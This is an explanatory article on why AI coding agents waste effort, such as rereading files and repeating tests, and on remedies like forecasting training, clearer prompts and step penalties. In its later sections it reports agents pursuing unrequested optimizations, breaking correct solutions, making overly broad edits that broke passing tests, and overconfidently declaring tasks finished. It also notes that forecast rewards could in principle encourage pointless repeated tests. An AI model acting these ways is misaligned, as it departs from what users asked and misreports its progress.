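After a subagent summarizes a file, the agent that called it usually still has to open the file, because an edit requires the exact text. Weinberger and Hozez tested this in a separate experiment. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had one attempt at each edit, could not look anything up, and had to reproduce the existing code character for character. With the full context, 27 of 40 edits could be applied to the file, compared with 15 when a program had compressed the context. On a subset of 29 tasks, adding exact excerpts of the relevant code to the compressed context raised the share of edits that could be applied from 31 to 83 percent. A subagent that returned the few lines its caller needed would prevent many of these rereads.

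Checking a file after a silent edit is also reasonable if such edits fail often enough. Suppose a check takes one step, and an unnoticed failure wastes five steps on testing and diagnosing code that never changed. Checking then saves steps on average if more than one edit in five fails. A read just before an edit is harder to justify, because the agent may already have the lines it needs. The published shares combine reads before and after a patch, so they give only an upper limit on how many rereads were checks after an edit.

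When a tool prints files without line numbers by default, an agent that needs them has to search a file it has just read. It could have avoided the second read by requesting line numbers from the start. A single case may reflect only the default, but a model that does this throughout a run has failed to adapt to its tools.

Rereads after a long interval are the hardest to judge. On the Matplotlib issue, MiniMax-M3 reread only 13 lines, but it had just run one test six times in ten steps while it kept reversing its diagnosis. A better editing tool would not have helped it settle on one.

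## Waste as a sign of a poor model of the code

MiniMax-M3 may have repeated reads and tests on the Matplotlib issue because it had a poor world model. An agent's world model is its representation of the state of the code and of what its next action will do. If poor world models cause much of the waste, an agent's redundant actions are evidence of how well it understands the code.

### The argument from belief

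An agent rarely reads a whole repository, so it acts on the parts it has seen and on expectations about the rest. *ANTE* (Ge, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) describes this situation as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of decisions under incomplete information. The hidden state is the contents of the repository and of the environment it runs in. At each step, the agent takes an action, which may change the state, and receives an observation that reveals part of it, such as the text of a file. The agent's belief is the probability it assigns to each possible state, given everything it has seen so far. An agent with the correct belief could act optimally without consulting its history again. Nobody can calculate that belief for a real repository, so agents have to rely on an approximation.

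Suppose an agent has read a function, the function has not changed, and its text is still in the context. The agent should be certain what a second read would return, so reading it again cannot change what the agent does next and only uses time and tokens. An agent that takes this waste into account would reread the function only if its beliefs about the code were imperfect. It may never have worked out how the function relates to the rest of the code, or it may be unsure whether an edit succeeded. It may also have in effect forgotten the function, because the model makes poor use of text that far back in the context.

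As with checks after a silent edit, how much doubt justifies a second look depends on the stakes. Let p be the agent's own estimate of the probability that it will make a mistake if it does not look again. Let L be the cost of that mistake and c the cost of the read. If the read would prevent the mistake, it is worth making when

pL > c

Frequent rereading can therefore mean that p is high, which would indicate a poor model of the code. But it can also mean that mistakes have serious consequences, or that the agent's objective gives little or no weight to c.

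A poor model does not always cause rereading either, because p is the agent's own estimate. An agent that misremembers a function's arguments but is certain of them will not look again. It will write a faulty edit and may fail quickly without repeating anything. An agent that becomes better at noticing gaps in its knowledge might reread more.

With these reservations, the argument leads to three predictions. Agents should waste more in settings they know less well, such as a rare programming language, because they can infer less from their training about code they haven't read. They should reread code more when they have probably forgotten it or hold an outdated belief about it, for instance long after the first read or just after an edit. And training that makes an agent predict more accurately should reduce its redundant actions.

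The rereads that Hu and colleagues sorted by situation are weak evidence for the second prediction, though they seem to fit it. Agents may make many of the rereads next to a patch because their editing tools give no feedback. Rereads after a long gap would be common in long runs even if agents forgot nothing. At least half of MiniMax-M3's rereads came ten or more steps after the first read, but in a run of average length for that model, 78 percent of all pairs of steps are at least that far apart. Within the first half of the run, where most rereads occur, 59 percent are. To show that agents forget, researchers would have to find that an agent becomes more likely to reread a piece of code as more steps pass after the first read.

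### The navigation trap

Some researchers infer from the order of an agent's actions that it has a poor model of the code. *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025), a benchmark from ByteDance and several universities, asks an agent to write a complete Python library from a specification in an otherwise empty folder. Strong models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to alternate between editing and testing, while weaker models tended to alternate between reading files and running shell commands to list folders or move between them, often with no edit in between. *NL2Repo-Bench* calls this the navigation trap and suggests that the agent is struggling to find the relevant files or to build a mental map of the repository.

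This is plausible because the folder contained no code at the start, so the agents were mostly looking for code they had written themselves. Runs were also long enough for an agent to lose track of it, averaging between 70 and 275 turns depending on the model.

However, the analysis does not measure the agent's map of the code. The same sequence of actions could occur because the harness had removed earlier text from the context, because the agent kept returning to a specification of about 18,800 tokens, or because the model habitually lists a folder before opening a file. Weaker models also differ from stronger ones in many ways besides their maps. A stronger case would require measuring what agents believe about the code without relying on their navigation, showing that they navigate more when those beliefs are less accurate, and testing whether giving them the missing map reduces the navigation.

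Qwen3-Thinking had the lowest score on the benchmark, passing 13.8 percent of the tests, but it also had the shortest runs, at 70 turns. It declared 49 percent of its tasks finished within 100 turns, which the developers attribute to overconfidence. If it misunderstood the repository, it seldom looked again to check.

### Asking agents to write down their map

*Theory of Code Space* (Sapunov, 2026) measured agents' beliefs more directly by asking for them. A program generated three Python codebases of 27 to 30 modules, with file names such as mod_a.py that reveal nothing about their contents. An agent could take 20 actions to explore a codebase, each of which could list a folder, open a file, search, or inspect the description of a single function or class. Searches returned only the locations of matches, so the agent had to open files to see the code.

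After every three actions, the harness prompted the agent to write down its current map of the code in a fixed format. The map covered the purpose of each component, the links between components, any design rules, and the areas the agent had not explored. Writing it did not use up any actions. About two-thirds of the true links were ordinary imports, which a program can find by reading the import statements. The rest required more interpretation, for instance where a configuration file determined which modules the program loaded.

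Sapunov compared the links in the final map with the true ones. Precision is the share of reported links that are correct, and recall is the share of true links that the agent reported. The main score, F1, combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Sapunov also compared the agent with simple programs that opened files by a fixed rule and extracted the links.

| Explorer | F1 | Precision | Recall |
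|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.676 | 0.782 | 0.597 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.664 | 0.983 | 0.502 |
| Program that opens configuration files first | 0.577 | 0.736 | 0.475 |
| Program that opens files at random | 0.538 | 1.000 | 0.368 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.470 | 0.642 | 0.373 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.321 | 0.764 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.242 | 1.000 | 0.138 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.147 | 0.897 | 0.080 |

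Four of the six models produced worse maps than a program that opened files at random. They had opened about as many files, so they mostly failed to report links visible in code they had already seen.

To separate exploring from understanding, Sapunov also gave two of the models their material without letting them choose it.

| How the model received the code | GPT-5.3-Codex | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
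| Chose its own actions | 0.676 | 0.469 |
| Received the results of an earlier GPT-5.3-Codex run | 0.665 | 0.561 |
| Received the 20 best-connected files, one at a time | 0.737 | 0.641 |
| Received every file at once | 0.457 | 0.696 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash did worst when it explored the code on its own, so its choice of files accounts for part of its low score. GPT-5.3-Codex did worst when it received all the code at once, and Sapunov suggests that the volume of text overwhelmed it. This matters for the argument from belief because it indicates that a model can have all the code in its context and still understand it poorly. Rereading one file might then help, even though it returns no new text.

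However, the gap of 0.219 for GPT-5.3-Codex overstates the benefit of exploring. While it explored, the model wrote a map every three actions and kept the earlier maps in its context. When it received every file at once, it wrote only one map. In a separate test, it explored without writing any intermediate maps and scored 0.538, only 0.081 above its score with every file at once. The scores in both conditions varied by more than that between codebases.

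That test is also close to the experiment missing for the navigation trap. Keeping its own maps raised GPT-5.3-Codex's score from 0.538 to 0.676, and on one codebase the model opened four more modules after a more structured map revealed gaps. So an explicit map can lead an agent to code it has not seen. But an explicit map had almost no effect on how well Gemini 2.5 Flash reported links.

Some models later left out components or links they had already found. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached its best score, 0.33, after nine actions and then dropped 12 correct links from a single map. Gemini 3 Flash listed only the three to five components it had examined most recently. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model than Gemini 2.5 Pro, never dropped a correct link.

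The lost links may still have been available to Gemini 2.5 Pro, because the earlier maps in which it had recorded them a few actions before stayed in the context. Sapunov suggests that it may have treated each request as a new summary rather than an update. If so, it failed to report its belief but had not necessarily lost it. The wording of the request did affect the scores. Only two of Gemini 2.5 Flash's 40 incorrect links were invented, while 45 percent had the wrong link type, and the instructions had not clearly defined the types. A change to the instructions raised its score by 0.141.

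Each model explored each codebase only once, with one set of instructions and one type of software design, and Sapunov calls the results preliminary. They support the premise that agents can have poor or unstable beliefs about code they have read. They do not show that these beliefs cause waste, because the study scores the agents' maps of the code without comparing them to repeated reads. The trajectories could be used to test this. If forgetting causes rereading, Gemini 2.5 Pro should have reopened files soon after it dropped their links from its map, and Gemini 2.5 Flash should have reopened fewer.

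### The same problems in a less familiar language

Comparing programming languages can help show how familiarity affects models' work, because models have seen far more code in some languages than in others. One large public collection of code contains about 200 gigabytes each of Python and Java, 12 gigabytes of Rust and even less OCaml. Wu, Anderson and Guha (2026), in *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*, gave five models the same 100 programming-contest problems in each of these languages. The models worked in Mini-SWE-agent and could run all the tests, with a limit of 40 turns and ten minutes per problem.

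The team estimated the effect of the programming language with a statistical model that gives each problem its own baseline token count, so that hard problems don't distort the comparison. OCaml took 1.28 to 1.69 times as many output tokens as Python, depending on the LLM. Success rates were similar in the two languages for every LLM except Gemma 4, which did much worse in OCaml.

The team also reconstructed every version of the solution that an agent saved, ran the tests on each one, and used a language model to label the work between consecutive versions. The table gives the results for the three open-weight models. Its last two rows show the share of these stretches of work that had a given purpose.

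| Python → OCaml | Gemma 4 | Qwen 3.6 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output tokens, relative to Python | 1.44 | 1.69 | 1.54 |
| Median turns to first correct solution | 1 → 2 | 1 → 6 | 1 → 3 |
| Fixing an identified bug | 7% → 15% | 14% → 36% | 0% → 13% |
| Returning to an earlier version | 3% → 24% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

Gemma 4 fits the argument best. In OCaml, 31 percent of its attempts that left the test results unchanged, with some tests still failing, restored code it had already tried. Most of its trouble was with the language itself, since 92 percent of its failed versions did not compile. On one problem it made 14 such attempts, and in the later turns it alternated between exact copies of two earlier versions. Once it identified the error, the same algorithm compiled and passed every test. An agent that correctly predicted the compiler's response would not have resubmitted code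 that had already failed.

Qwen 3.6 had the largest increase in cost but never returned to an earlier version. Most of its extra work went into fixing errors it had identified, and each fix tested something new. It also sometimes worked around the unfamiliar language. On one problem, it spent 12 turns developing a solution in Python before translating it to OCaml, which may be a sensible use of tokens for a model that knows Python better. Unfamiliarity with the language raised costs for all the models, but it led only Gemma 4 to return to earlier versions.

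Familiarity does not explain all of the differences either. GLM-5.2 used 1.34 times as many tokens in Java as in Python, although the public collection contains similar amounts of both. It also used slightly more in Rust than in OCaml. Languages also differ in how much code they require and how strictly they check a program before it runs. A strict compiler rejects faults that would appear in Python only during execution, if at all.

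More importantly, the agents had no repository to remember in these problems, only a short problem statement, a set of tests and their own program. Wu and colleagues provide good evidence that agents do more work when they cannot predict how a language will behave, and that a weaker model may repeat the same steps without making progress. Their results provide little evidence about whether an agent rereads a large codebase because it has lost track of its structure.

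### Clean and messy versions of the same code

Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, varied the repository and kept the agent fixed. They created six pairs of repositories. The two repositories in each pair behaved identically but differed in how clean the code was. For three pairs, agents made a clean repository messier, for example by duplicating logic, adding unused code and merging small functions into larger ones. For the other three, agents cleaned up a messy repository. Both researchers work for SonarSource, which sells the analysis program the study uses to measure cleanliness, so the company benefits from evidence that cleanliness matters.

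Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 33 tasks ten times each on a cleaner and a messier version of the code. It passed 91.3 percent of the hidden tests on the cleaner code and 92.1 percent on the messier code. On the cleaner code, it used 7.1 percent fewer input tokens and reread files it had already edited 33.8 percent less often.

| Cleaner code compared with messier code | Revisits | Input tokens | Distinct files read |
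|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that span several modules | −50.8% | −10.7% | −0.6% |
| Tasks in one dense region of code | −20.2% | +1.8% | +11.2% |
| All tasks | −33.8% | −7.1% | +3.2% |

Trivedi and Schmitt interpret revisits as a sign of uncertainty about an earlier edit. This fits the belief argument, because the effects of a change are harder to predict in tangled code. Revisits fell in all six pairs, though the drop ranged from 7 to 69 percent. The model, harness and tasks were the same on both sides of each pair, so the difference must come from the code or from chance.

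File layout could also produce some of this difference without any change in the agent's beliefs. If two functions share a file in the messy version but have separate files in the clean one, an agent that edits the first function and then reads the second revisits a file only in the messy version. This may explain much of the result for dense regions, where the agent read more distinct files in the cleaner code. It is less likely to explain the result for tasks that span several modules, where the number of files barely changed but revisits still halved.

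A revisit follows an edit, so it isn't necessarily redundant. But Claude Code shows the updated code after an edit, so an agent that returns to the file only to check its change often learns nothing new. The count of revisits doesn't distinguish these checks from visits to other parts of the file.

Input token use varied far more than one would expect from the revisits. Excluding six simple control tasks, the agent used fewer input tokens on the cleaner code in 16 tasks and more in 11, with differences ranging from −47 to +44 percent. Across ten attempts at the same task on the same version, the highest input token count was typically about 2.5 times the lowest. The study supports a link between revisits and hard-to-follow code, but an agent's token use on a single task is a poor guide to how well it understood the code.

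### Training agents to forecast results

If poor predictions cause waste, training an agent to predict should reduce it. Ge and colleagues trained coding agents to write down a belief before every action. In it, the agent summarizes the situation in one sentence, predicts whether the command will finish without an error and whether the test or other check it runs will pass, and decides whether to trust those predictions.

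The agents first learned to write these statements by imitating 12,500 successful trajectories, to which the team had added forecasts based on the recorded results. They then attempted further tasks under reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to the rewards its attempts receive, while a program compared each forecast with the actual result. When a test gave a clear result, a correct forecast that the agent trusted earned 0.05 and an incorrect one lost 0.0625. Declining to trust a forecast cost 0.02. If q is the probability that the forecast is right, trusting it has an expected reward of

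0.05q − 0.0625(1 − q)

This is better than declining when q is above about 38 percent and positive when q is above about 56 percent. The method also compares steps that had the same forecast in different attempts at the same task, so a good step can gain some credit even in a failed attempt.

During reinforcement learning, the forecast accuracy of the largest model, Qwen3-32B, rose from 44 to 69 percent on tests with a clear result. This agent was compared with others trained on the same original trajectories and tool calls.

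| Training of Qwen3-32B | Resolve rate on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| No belief statements | 51.0% |
| Written memory of earlier steps | 52.4% |
| Forecasts, without rewards for individual steps | 54.2% |
| Forecasts, with rewards for individual steps | 57.2% |

The full method scored 6.2 points higher than matched training without belief statements. Recording the past added only 1.4 points, less than looking ahead did.

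About half of the gain came from rewards for individual steps. These may teach an agent which actions work without improving its understanding of the code. The trained model also beat its matched counterpart by an average of 6.2 points on eleven other benchmarks, including mathematics and science questions that involve no repository, so the training may have improved its general reasoning.

Run lengths matter more than the resolve rate for judging waste. The number of steps and generated tokens per run held steady during reinforcement learning, even as the forecasts became much more accurate. The agents may have replaced redundant steps with useful ones, but Ge and colleagues do not analyze redundant actions. Their results therefore support the claim that better prediction makes an agent more successful, but do not show whether it makes the agent less wasteful.

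There is also reason to doubt that this kind of training would reduce rereading, because the agent forecasts test results and errors, not the contents of files. It can correctly predict that a read will finish without an error even if it doesn't remember what the file contains. The reward could in principle even encourage repeated tests, because the result of a test on unchanged code is easy to forecast and every correct, trusted forecast earns 0.05. Run lengths stayed steady, so there is no sign that this happened on a large scale.

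Rechecking code can be useful when an agent's belief about it is out of date. In one of the team's examples, the task was to fix a crash in the Python library Requests. At step 35, the agent with a written memory noted that a function contained its original code, so the agent's earlier edits had disappeared, possibly because of a Git command that sets changes aside. The agent needed that information, although it still failed the task after 50 steps. The forecasting agent solved the issue in 27 steps. Four of those were consecutive checks, which were worthwhile because the agent did not yet know whether its own change had caused the test failures.

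A change in training data has directly reduced repeated reads, though only slightly. In *SWE-Trail*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had GLM-5.1 attempt 300 issues and used a program to look for useful decision points in the attempts. When a new run reached a similar point, the agent proposed several next actions without seeing the earlier attempts. The program briefly tried two of them from the same starting state and continued with the one that made better progress. Repeated file reads fell from 7.59 to 7.01 per run, or about 8 percent, compared with the same procedure without information from earlier attempts. Actions fell from 40.89 to 39.51 per run.

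Models trained on these runs also took fewer actions and repeated fewer reads on new tasks. They resolved 2.2 percentage points more tasks on SWE-bench Multilingual and 0.9 points more on SWE-bench Pro than models trained on the runs collected without that information, but both 95 percent confidence intervals include zero.

This training did not include a prediction task. In every earlier failed attempt at one issue, the agent had edited the code and then kept reading without running a test, so the program compared further reading with testing at that point and chose testing. A model trained on many such runs may reread less because it has learned to test sooner, even if its model of the code is no better.

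## Waste as a sign of a misunderstood objective

An agent can become less wasteful without understanding the code any better if it adopts a habit such as testing sooner or if its objective changes. Even an agent that knows a codebase perfectly has no reason to limit its effort if nothing in its objective penalizes extra work.

An agent's objective can lead to waste in three ways. The agent may misread what the user wants, for instance by tidying a whole module when the user wanted one bug fixed. It may understand the request, but neither the user nor its training gave it a reason to limit its effort, so extra checking is reasonable given its objective. Or it may know what the user wants and how much effort to spend, but be unable to tell whether it has finished or whether the task is beyond its ability.

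Each of these problems needs a different remedy. A clearer request should help an agent that misreads the aim, and a stated budget should help one that has no reason to limit its effort. An agent that cannot tell whether its patch is right needs a better test or a better estimate of how likely the patch is to be right, and the other two remedies do little for it. A single run can also combine these problems. In the Django run in which Sonnet 4.6 ran two sets of tests 40 times, the agent knew what the issue asked for but not whether it was allowed to change a test, so it could not decide how to finish.

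### When another check is worth its cost

An agent that takes cost into account should continue only if

gain in the probability of success × value of a success > cost of continuing

Suppose a correct patch is worth $5 to the user and a check costs $0.10. The check is worth running only if it raises the probability of success by at least 0.10/5 = 0.02, or two percentage points.

The value of a check depends on what the agent already knows. Suppose the agent is 90 percent sure of its patch, a new test would expose half of all faulty patches, and the agent could repair 60 percent of the faults it found. The test adds 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.03 to the probability of success. That is worth 15 cents, so the agent should run the test. If the patch passes, the chance that it is faulty falls to 0.05/0.95, or 5.3 percent. A second test that would expose half of the faulty patches the first one missed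 would add only 1.6 percentage points, worth 8 cents, so the agent should submit the patch without running it.

An agent that gives no weight to effort would run every test that adds even a little information. But rerunning the same test on unchanged code normally adds nothing, so such an agent would be indifferent to it. Ignoring effort can therefore explain why an agent runs too many different checks, but exact repeats need a further cause, such as habit or doubt about the earlier result.

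The rule also covers an agent that is stuck. If another 50 cents of work has less than a 10 percent chance of producing a $5 success, the agent should give up.

### How an unclear request raises the cost

If agents waste effort because they are unsure what the user wants, vaguer requests should cost more. For *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, Smékal (2026) wrote twelve versions of the request for each of five tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The model Kimi K3 attempted each version 45 times across three effort settings in Mini-SWE-agent, for 2,700 runs.

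Cutting a full specification to a bare user story raised spending by 29.7 percent on average and by 115 percent on one task. The solve rate did not measurably change, but it had little room to rise because agents solved four of the five tasks at least 98 percent of the time.

The detailed results suggest that agents needed a concrete example more than an explanation of the aim. Removing the acceptance scenarios, which describe specific cases and their expected results, added 7.0 percent to the number of turns. Removing the success criteria, which state the same requirements in general terms, had no measurable effect. The cheapest of the twelve versions stated the solution. Of the other eleven, the raw output of a failing test was the cheapest on four of the five tasks at low effort. That output contains little about what the user wants, but it gives the agent something to run.

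The additional work may not have been wasteful, since the agent had to find out what the request left out. Vagueness also doesn't explain why the same agent spends much more on one attempt than on another. Costs typically varied by a factor of 1.34 between repeated runs, and no version of the request changed this factor much.

Weinberger and Hozez, who work for the AI efficiency company PointFive, also tested defective requests in their August 2026 study. When they told the agent only that something was wrong in a certain area and asked it to improve that area, reasoning rose to 1.44 times the normal amount and the success rate fell to 83 percent, the lowest in the study. A false hint about the bug's location raised reasoning to 2.61 times the normal amount. Irrelevant background about the organization had almost no effect.

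### Asking for alternatives, deeper thought or certainty

In their main experiment, Weinberger and Hozez ran agents 4,644 times on 24 small coding tasks. They compared runs on the same task with the same model and harness, so that only the wording of the request differed. The plain prompt contained the goal, the files in scope, the acceptance criteria, the test command and an instruction to stop when the tests passed. Other versions added a sentence or two. The table shows the range of each effect across the models on which they confirmed it.

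| Added instruction | Reasoning compared with the plain prompt | What the agent did differently |
|---|---|---|
| Develop several approaches, compare them and implement the best | 2.4–7.4 times | Worked out and discarded about three more approaches |
| Think very deeply | 1.6–2.2 times | Wrote more text, but with no more hypotheses or evidence |
| Be certain beyond any doubt | 1.3–1.9 times | Made about two more tool calls after the tests had passed |
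| The same requirements, restated | About the same | Nothing measurable |
| Work efficiently and stop when the criteria pass | 0.5–1.2 times | Nothing measurable in diagnosis or testing |

Asking agents for several approaches did not make them more successful: they solved 95.2 percent of the tasks with this instruction and 96.5 percent without it. In the reasoning that Weinberger and Hozez examined, no discarded approach contained a solution that an agent with the plain prompt had looked for and missed. But the tasks were small, and few involved a real choice between designs, where comparing approaches would be most likely to help.

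These agents understood the request and did what the user asked, but the request itself was wasteful. A user who demands certainty beyond any doubt is in effect telling the agent to ignore how much time and computation checking takes. In Claude Code, this demand made Claude Sonnet 5 produce about four times as many output tokens, though the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 8.6 times.

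The efficiency instruction made little difference to five of the six models in the main comparison, probably because the plain prompt already included a stopping rule and left little waste to cut. In 94 percent of all runs, the agent never repeated a test that had passed.

A language model graded 2,801 runs for redundant verification, meaning repeated checks of facts already settled, without being told which prompt the agent had received. The 213 runs with the most redundant verification cost 18 times as much as the median run with none, and succeeded about as often.

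Redundant checks probably caused only part of the 18-fold gap. The heavy runs made 2.5 times as many tool calls as the clean ones, and the comparison pools models and harnesses with very different costs. If many of the heavy runs came from Claude Code, its long opening text would account for much of the difference. Comparing runs with and without the demand for certainty gives a better estimate of the effect of extra checking, because only the wording changed. That difference was far smaller.

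### When stopping early fails and more effort pays

In a separate experiment, the efficiency instruction caused failures. On a task with an ambiguous specification, Claude Sonnet 5 failed the hidden tests in three of five runs with the instruction and in none of five without it. The visible tests passed, so the agent stopped without opening a repository file that contained the relevant requirements. Five runs per version are too few to estimate the size of the effect, but the mechanism is clear. The instruction to stop once the visible criteria were met led the agent to skip the file. Under the stopping rule, the agent should have opened it, because doing so would have taken very little effort and greatly raised the chance of success.

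More effort can also be worth the cost. Weinberger and Hozez ran Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code on 25 hard tasks from Verified, with one main run per task at each of three effort levels. The total costs below are calculated from their reported costs per solved task.

| | Low effort | High effort | Extra-high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5: tasks solved | 12 | 19 | 17 |
| Sonnet 5: total cost | $21 | $44 | $51 |
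| Opus 5: tasks solved | 17 | 18 | 16 |
| Opus 5: total cost | $13 | $34 | $58 |

Sonnet 5 solved seven more tasks at high effort than at low effort and cost $23 more, or about $3.30 for each additional success. That is worthwhile if a success is worth $5. For Opus 5, the same change cost $21 more and produced only one additional success. Above high effort, both models cost more and solved fewer tasks.

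Sonnet 5's seven additional successes may not all be real. When the team reran ten tasks on which two effort levels had produced different results, agents solved six of them at both levels. If only four of the seven gains were real, each would have cost $5.70, and the higher setting would no longer be worth it. But in three cases where the low-effort agent had left a change incomplete across several modules, a second run at extra-high effort again solved the task.

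Doing more work can even lower the chance of success. In one run at extra-high effort, Opus 5 made an unnecessarily broad edit that broke tests that had been passing.

### Work after the first correct solution

Programming-contest problems with visible tests are good for studying when agents stop, because they leave little doubt about the aim. In their comparison of programming languages, Wu and colleagues told agents that only the provided tests mattered and that they should submit as soon as these passed. The team later ran the tests on every version an agent had saved to find when the agent first had a correct solution, even if it had not checked. The table gives medians for Python.

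| Model | Output tokens up to the first correct solution | Output tokens afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 1,820 | 3,628 |
| Qwen 3.6 | 1,756 | 294 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 878 | 104 |
| GLM-5.2 | 758 | 117 |
| GPT-5.5 | 606 | 42 |

GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6 stopped almost at once, allowing for the tokens an agent needs to run the tests and submit its answer. With a clear aim, an explicit stopping rule and a decisive test, capable models did very little unnecessary work at the end of a run.

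Gemma 4 used twice as many tokens after solving a problem as before, partly because it often had no test result showing that it had succeeded. In 44 runs across the four languages, it wrote a correct solution but never got a passing test result, and in 43 of those it never ran the tests. The 16 such runs in Python continued for a median of 45,518 tokens. A harness that stopped the agent the first time it ran the tests and they passed would not have shortened these runs.

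Gemma 4 also pursued aims the user had not set. When it rewrote Python solutions that were already correct, more than half of the changes were cosmetic or meant to make the program faster. On one problem, it had the right answer at turn 2 but kept revising until time ran out and never submitted. On another, it decided a correct solution might be too slow, broke it while optimizing, repaired it, and then submitted a version that failed.

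In real repositories, agents rarely get such a decisive signal, because they cannot see the hidden tests and often write their own. *Done, But Still Working* (2026), which studies when coding agents should stop and which of their intermediate patches to submit, warns that if an agent stops as soon as its own tests pass, and those tests are weak, human reviewers receive less thoroughly verified patches. Some of the checking that looks excessive on SWE-bench may therefore be a reasonable response to doubt about the tests.

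### Unsolved tasks and forecasts of cost

Agents must also decide when to give up. The models that Bai and colleagues tested generally used more tokens on the 100 tasks none of them solved than on the tasks they all solved. Models that used more tokens than others on the solved tasks also tended to use more on the unsolved ones.

It may still have been reasonable for the agents to continue, because a task that no model solved may have looked solvable during the run. The benchmark's tests are also flawed, and may have rejected correct patches on some of the 100 unsolved tasks.

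To apply the stopping rule, an agent also needs to estimate the cost of continuing. Bai and colleagues tested a related ability by asking eight models to forecast their token use before starting a task. Each model could explore the repository and run commands, but had to return an estimate instead of a fix. The highest correlation between forecast and actual use was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's output tokens. That correlation accounts for about 15 percent of the variation. All the models systematically underestimated their token use, especially for input.

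Forecasts can also be expensive. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 spent more than twice as much on the forecast as on the task itself, while GPT-5.2 spent less than 6 percent of the task's cost and still reached a moderate correlation. Measuring a trial run may work better than asking the model for a forecast. In Smékal's experiment, one 11-cent trial run predicted the cost of the same task under other wordings and effort levels with a median error of 36 percent, compared with 161 percent for predictions based only on other tasks.

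An agent that underestimates its costs will start too many tasks, but a forecast made before the start is little help in deciding whether to continue halfway through. *BAGEN* (2026) addresses that decision by having models either estimate the budget still needed or declare the task impossible. It compares the tokens saved on failing runs with the number of runs that a model would wrongly abandon. Both matter because a model that gives up too readily can save a lot of money while abandoning tasks it could have finished.

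### Seven instructions that reduced waste

Hu and colleagues tested whether instructions could reduce the rereads, near-copied scripts and repeated tests they had found. They wrote seven general instructions and placed them in the agent's opening text for every task:

1. Before reading a file, state what you expect to find and why.
2. Reuse what is already in the context, and give a reason for any reread.
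3. Edit the lines that need to change instead of overwriting the file.
4. Find out how the project runs its tests before running them.
5. Save test output to a file and search that file instead of rerunning the test.
6. Save reusable scripts and revise them instead of creating numbered copies.
7. If repeated actions produce no new evidence, stop, state what is uncertain and try something different. If you remain stuck on a side problem, submit the best current patch.

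They compared these with rules written by the agents' own models. Each model examined its earlier trajectories, including the steps the detectors had flagged, and produced 23 to 41 rules. The table shows how each set changed the average cost per task. Its last column spreads the cost of generating the rules over the 300 test tasks.

| Benchmark and agent | Developer-written | Agent-written | Agent-written, including the cost of writing |
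|---|---|---|---|
| Verified: Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | −13.9% | −1.4% | +12.5% |
| Verified: Mini-SWE-agent, Sonnet 4.6 | −41.7% | −22.3% | −2.7% |
| Verified: Mini-SWE-agent, MiniMax-M3 | −16.0% | +0.2% | +4.4% |
| Verified: Mini-SWE-agent, Qwen-3.5 Plus | −11.3% | −0.7% | +11.6% |
| Pro: Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | −1.5% | −8.9% | −0.5% |
| Pro: Mini-SWE-agent, Sonnet 4.6 | −33.0% | −6.1% | +5.8% |
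| Pro: Mini-SWE-agent, MiniMax-M3 | −7.9% | −11.9% | −9.7% |
| Pro: Mini-SWE-agent, Qwen-3.5 Plus | +3.6% | −2.2% | +8.5% |

The developer-written instructions reduced cost by 7.88 to 41.73 percent in six of the eight settings, and the changes in the other two were within normal variation. The success rate fell measurably only for Claude Code on Verified, by 1.5 percentage points. Smaller losses could have gone unnoticed, since most settings with instructions had only one run per task.

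The agent-written rules measurably reduced cost in three settings. Many of them, such as advice on passing unusual characters to the shell, were too specific to help elsewhere. The cost of generating the rules would matter less to a company that used them on thousands of tasks. The comparison also leaves out the developers' own time.

For Sonnet 4.6 in Mini-SWE-agent, the savings far exceeded the cost of the actions that disappeared. On Verified, the seven instructions reduced rereads by 52 percent, near-copied scripts by 66 percent and repeated tests by 39 percent. If these behaviors accounted for the same shares of cost as on the original 300 tasks, those reductions would save about 12 percent, but the actual saving was nearly 42 percent.

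Hu and colleagues give two reasons for such differences. A shorter run re-sends the accumulated context fewer times, and an agent that skips a needless test also skips the reasoning and actions that the result would have prompted. The instructions may also have reduced waste that the detectors do not count. The third instruction, for example, saves the output tokens an agent would use to write out a whole file again.

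Repeated tests in Claude Code were harder to prevent. Sonnet 4.6 wrote a rule for it against rerunning a test command unless the code had changed, yet repeated tests rose by 13 percent on Verified. With the developers' instructions, they fell by only 5 percent. These counts vary considerably from run to run, so the rise may be due to chance. But the model wrote the rule and still didn't follow it reliably, so ignorance of the rule cannot be the whole explanation.

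### Putting a price on effort during training

Developers can also penalize extra steps in the training reward, but many do not. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes DeepSWE, a coding agent rewarded only for verified completion of the task. Under such a scheme, a success after 80 steps earns the same reward as one after 20, so training gives the agent little reason to save steps unless it risks reaching a limit.

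*Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a cost term. The total reward for a trajectory τ is

R_final(τ) = R(τ) + R_length(τ)

where R is 1 if the patch passes the tests and 0 if it does not. R_length is a penalty that begins when the run exceeds a set number of steps and grows linearly from there. If each step beyond the threshold costs d, another step is worth taking only if it raises the probability of success by more than d. This is the stopping rule with the value of a success set to 1.

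The trained agent resolved 39.0 percent of SWE-bench Verified, a good result for an openly available model in 2025. This shows that an agent can learn to solve issues while being penalized for long runs, but the score reflects the whole training procedure and does not isolate the effect of the penalty. The penalty does not apply to redundant reads before the threshold, and beyond the threshold it applies equally to useful and pointless tests.

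Commercial developers have adopted similar ideas. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor rewarded its coding model, Composer 2.5, for brevity and elegance as well as success. Brief output is not the same as a short run, but Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* also reports work on "effort calibration", which the company considers useful in practice and poorly measured by existing benchmarks.

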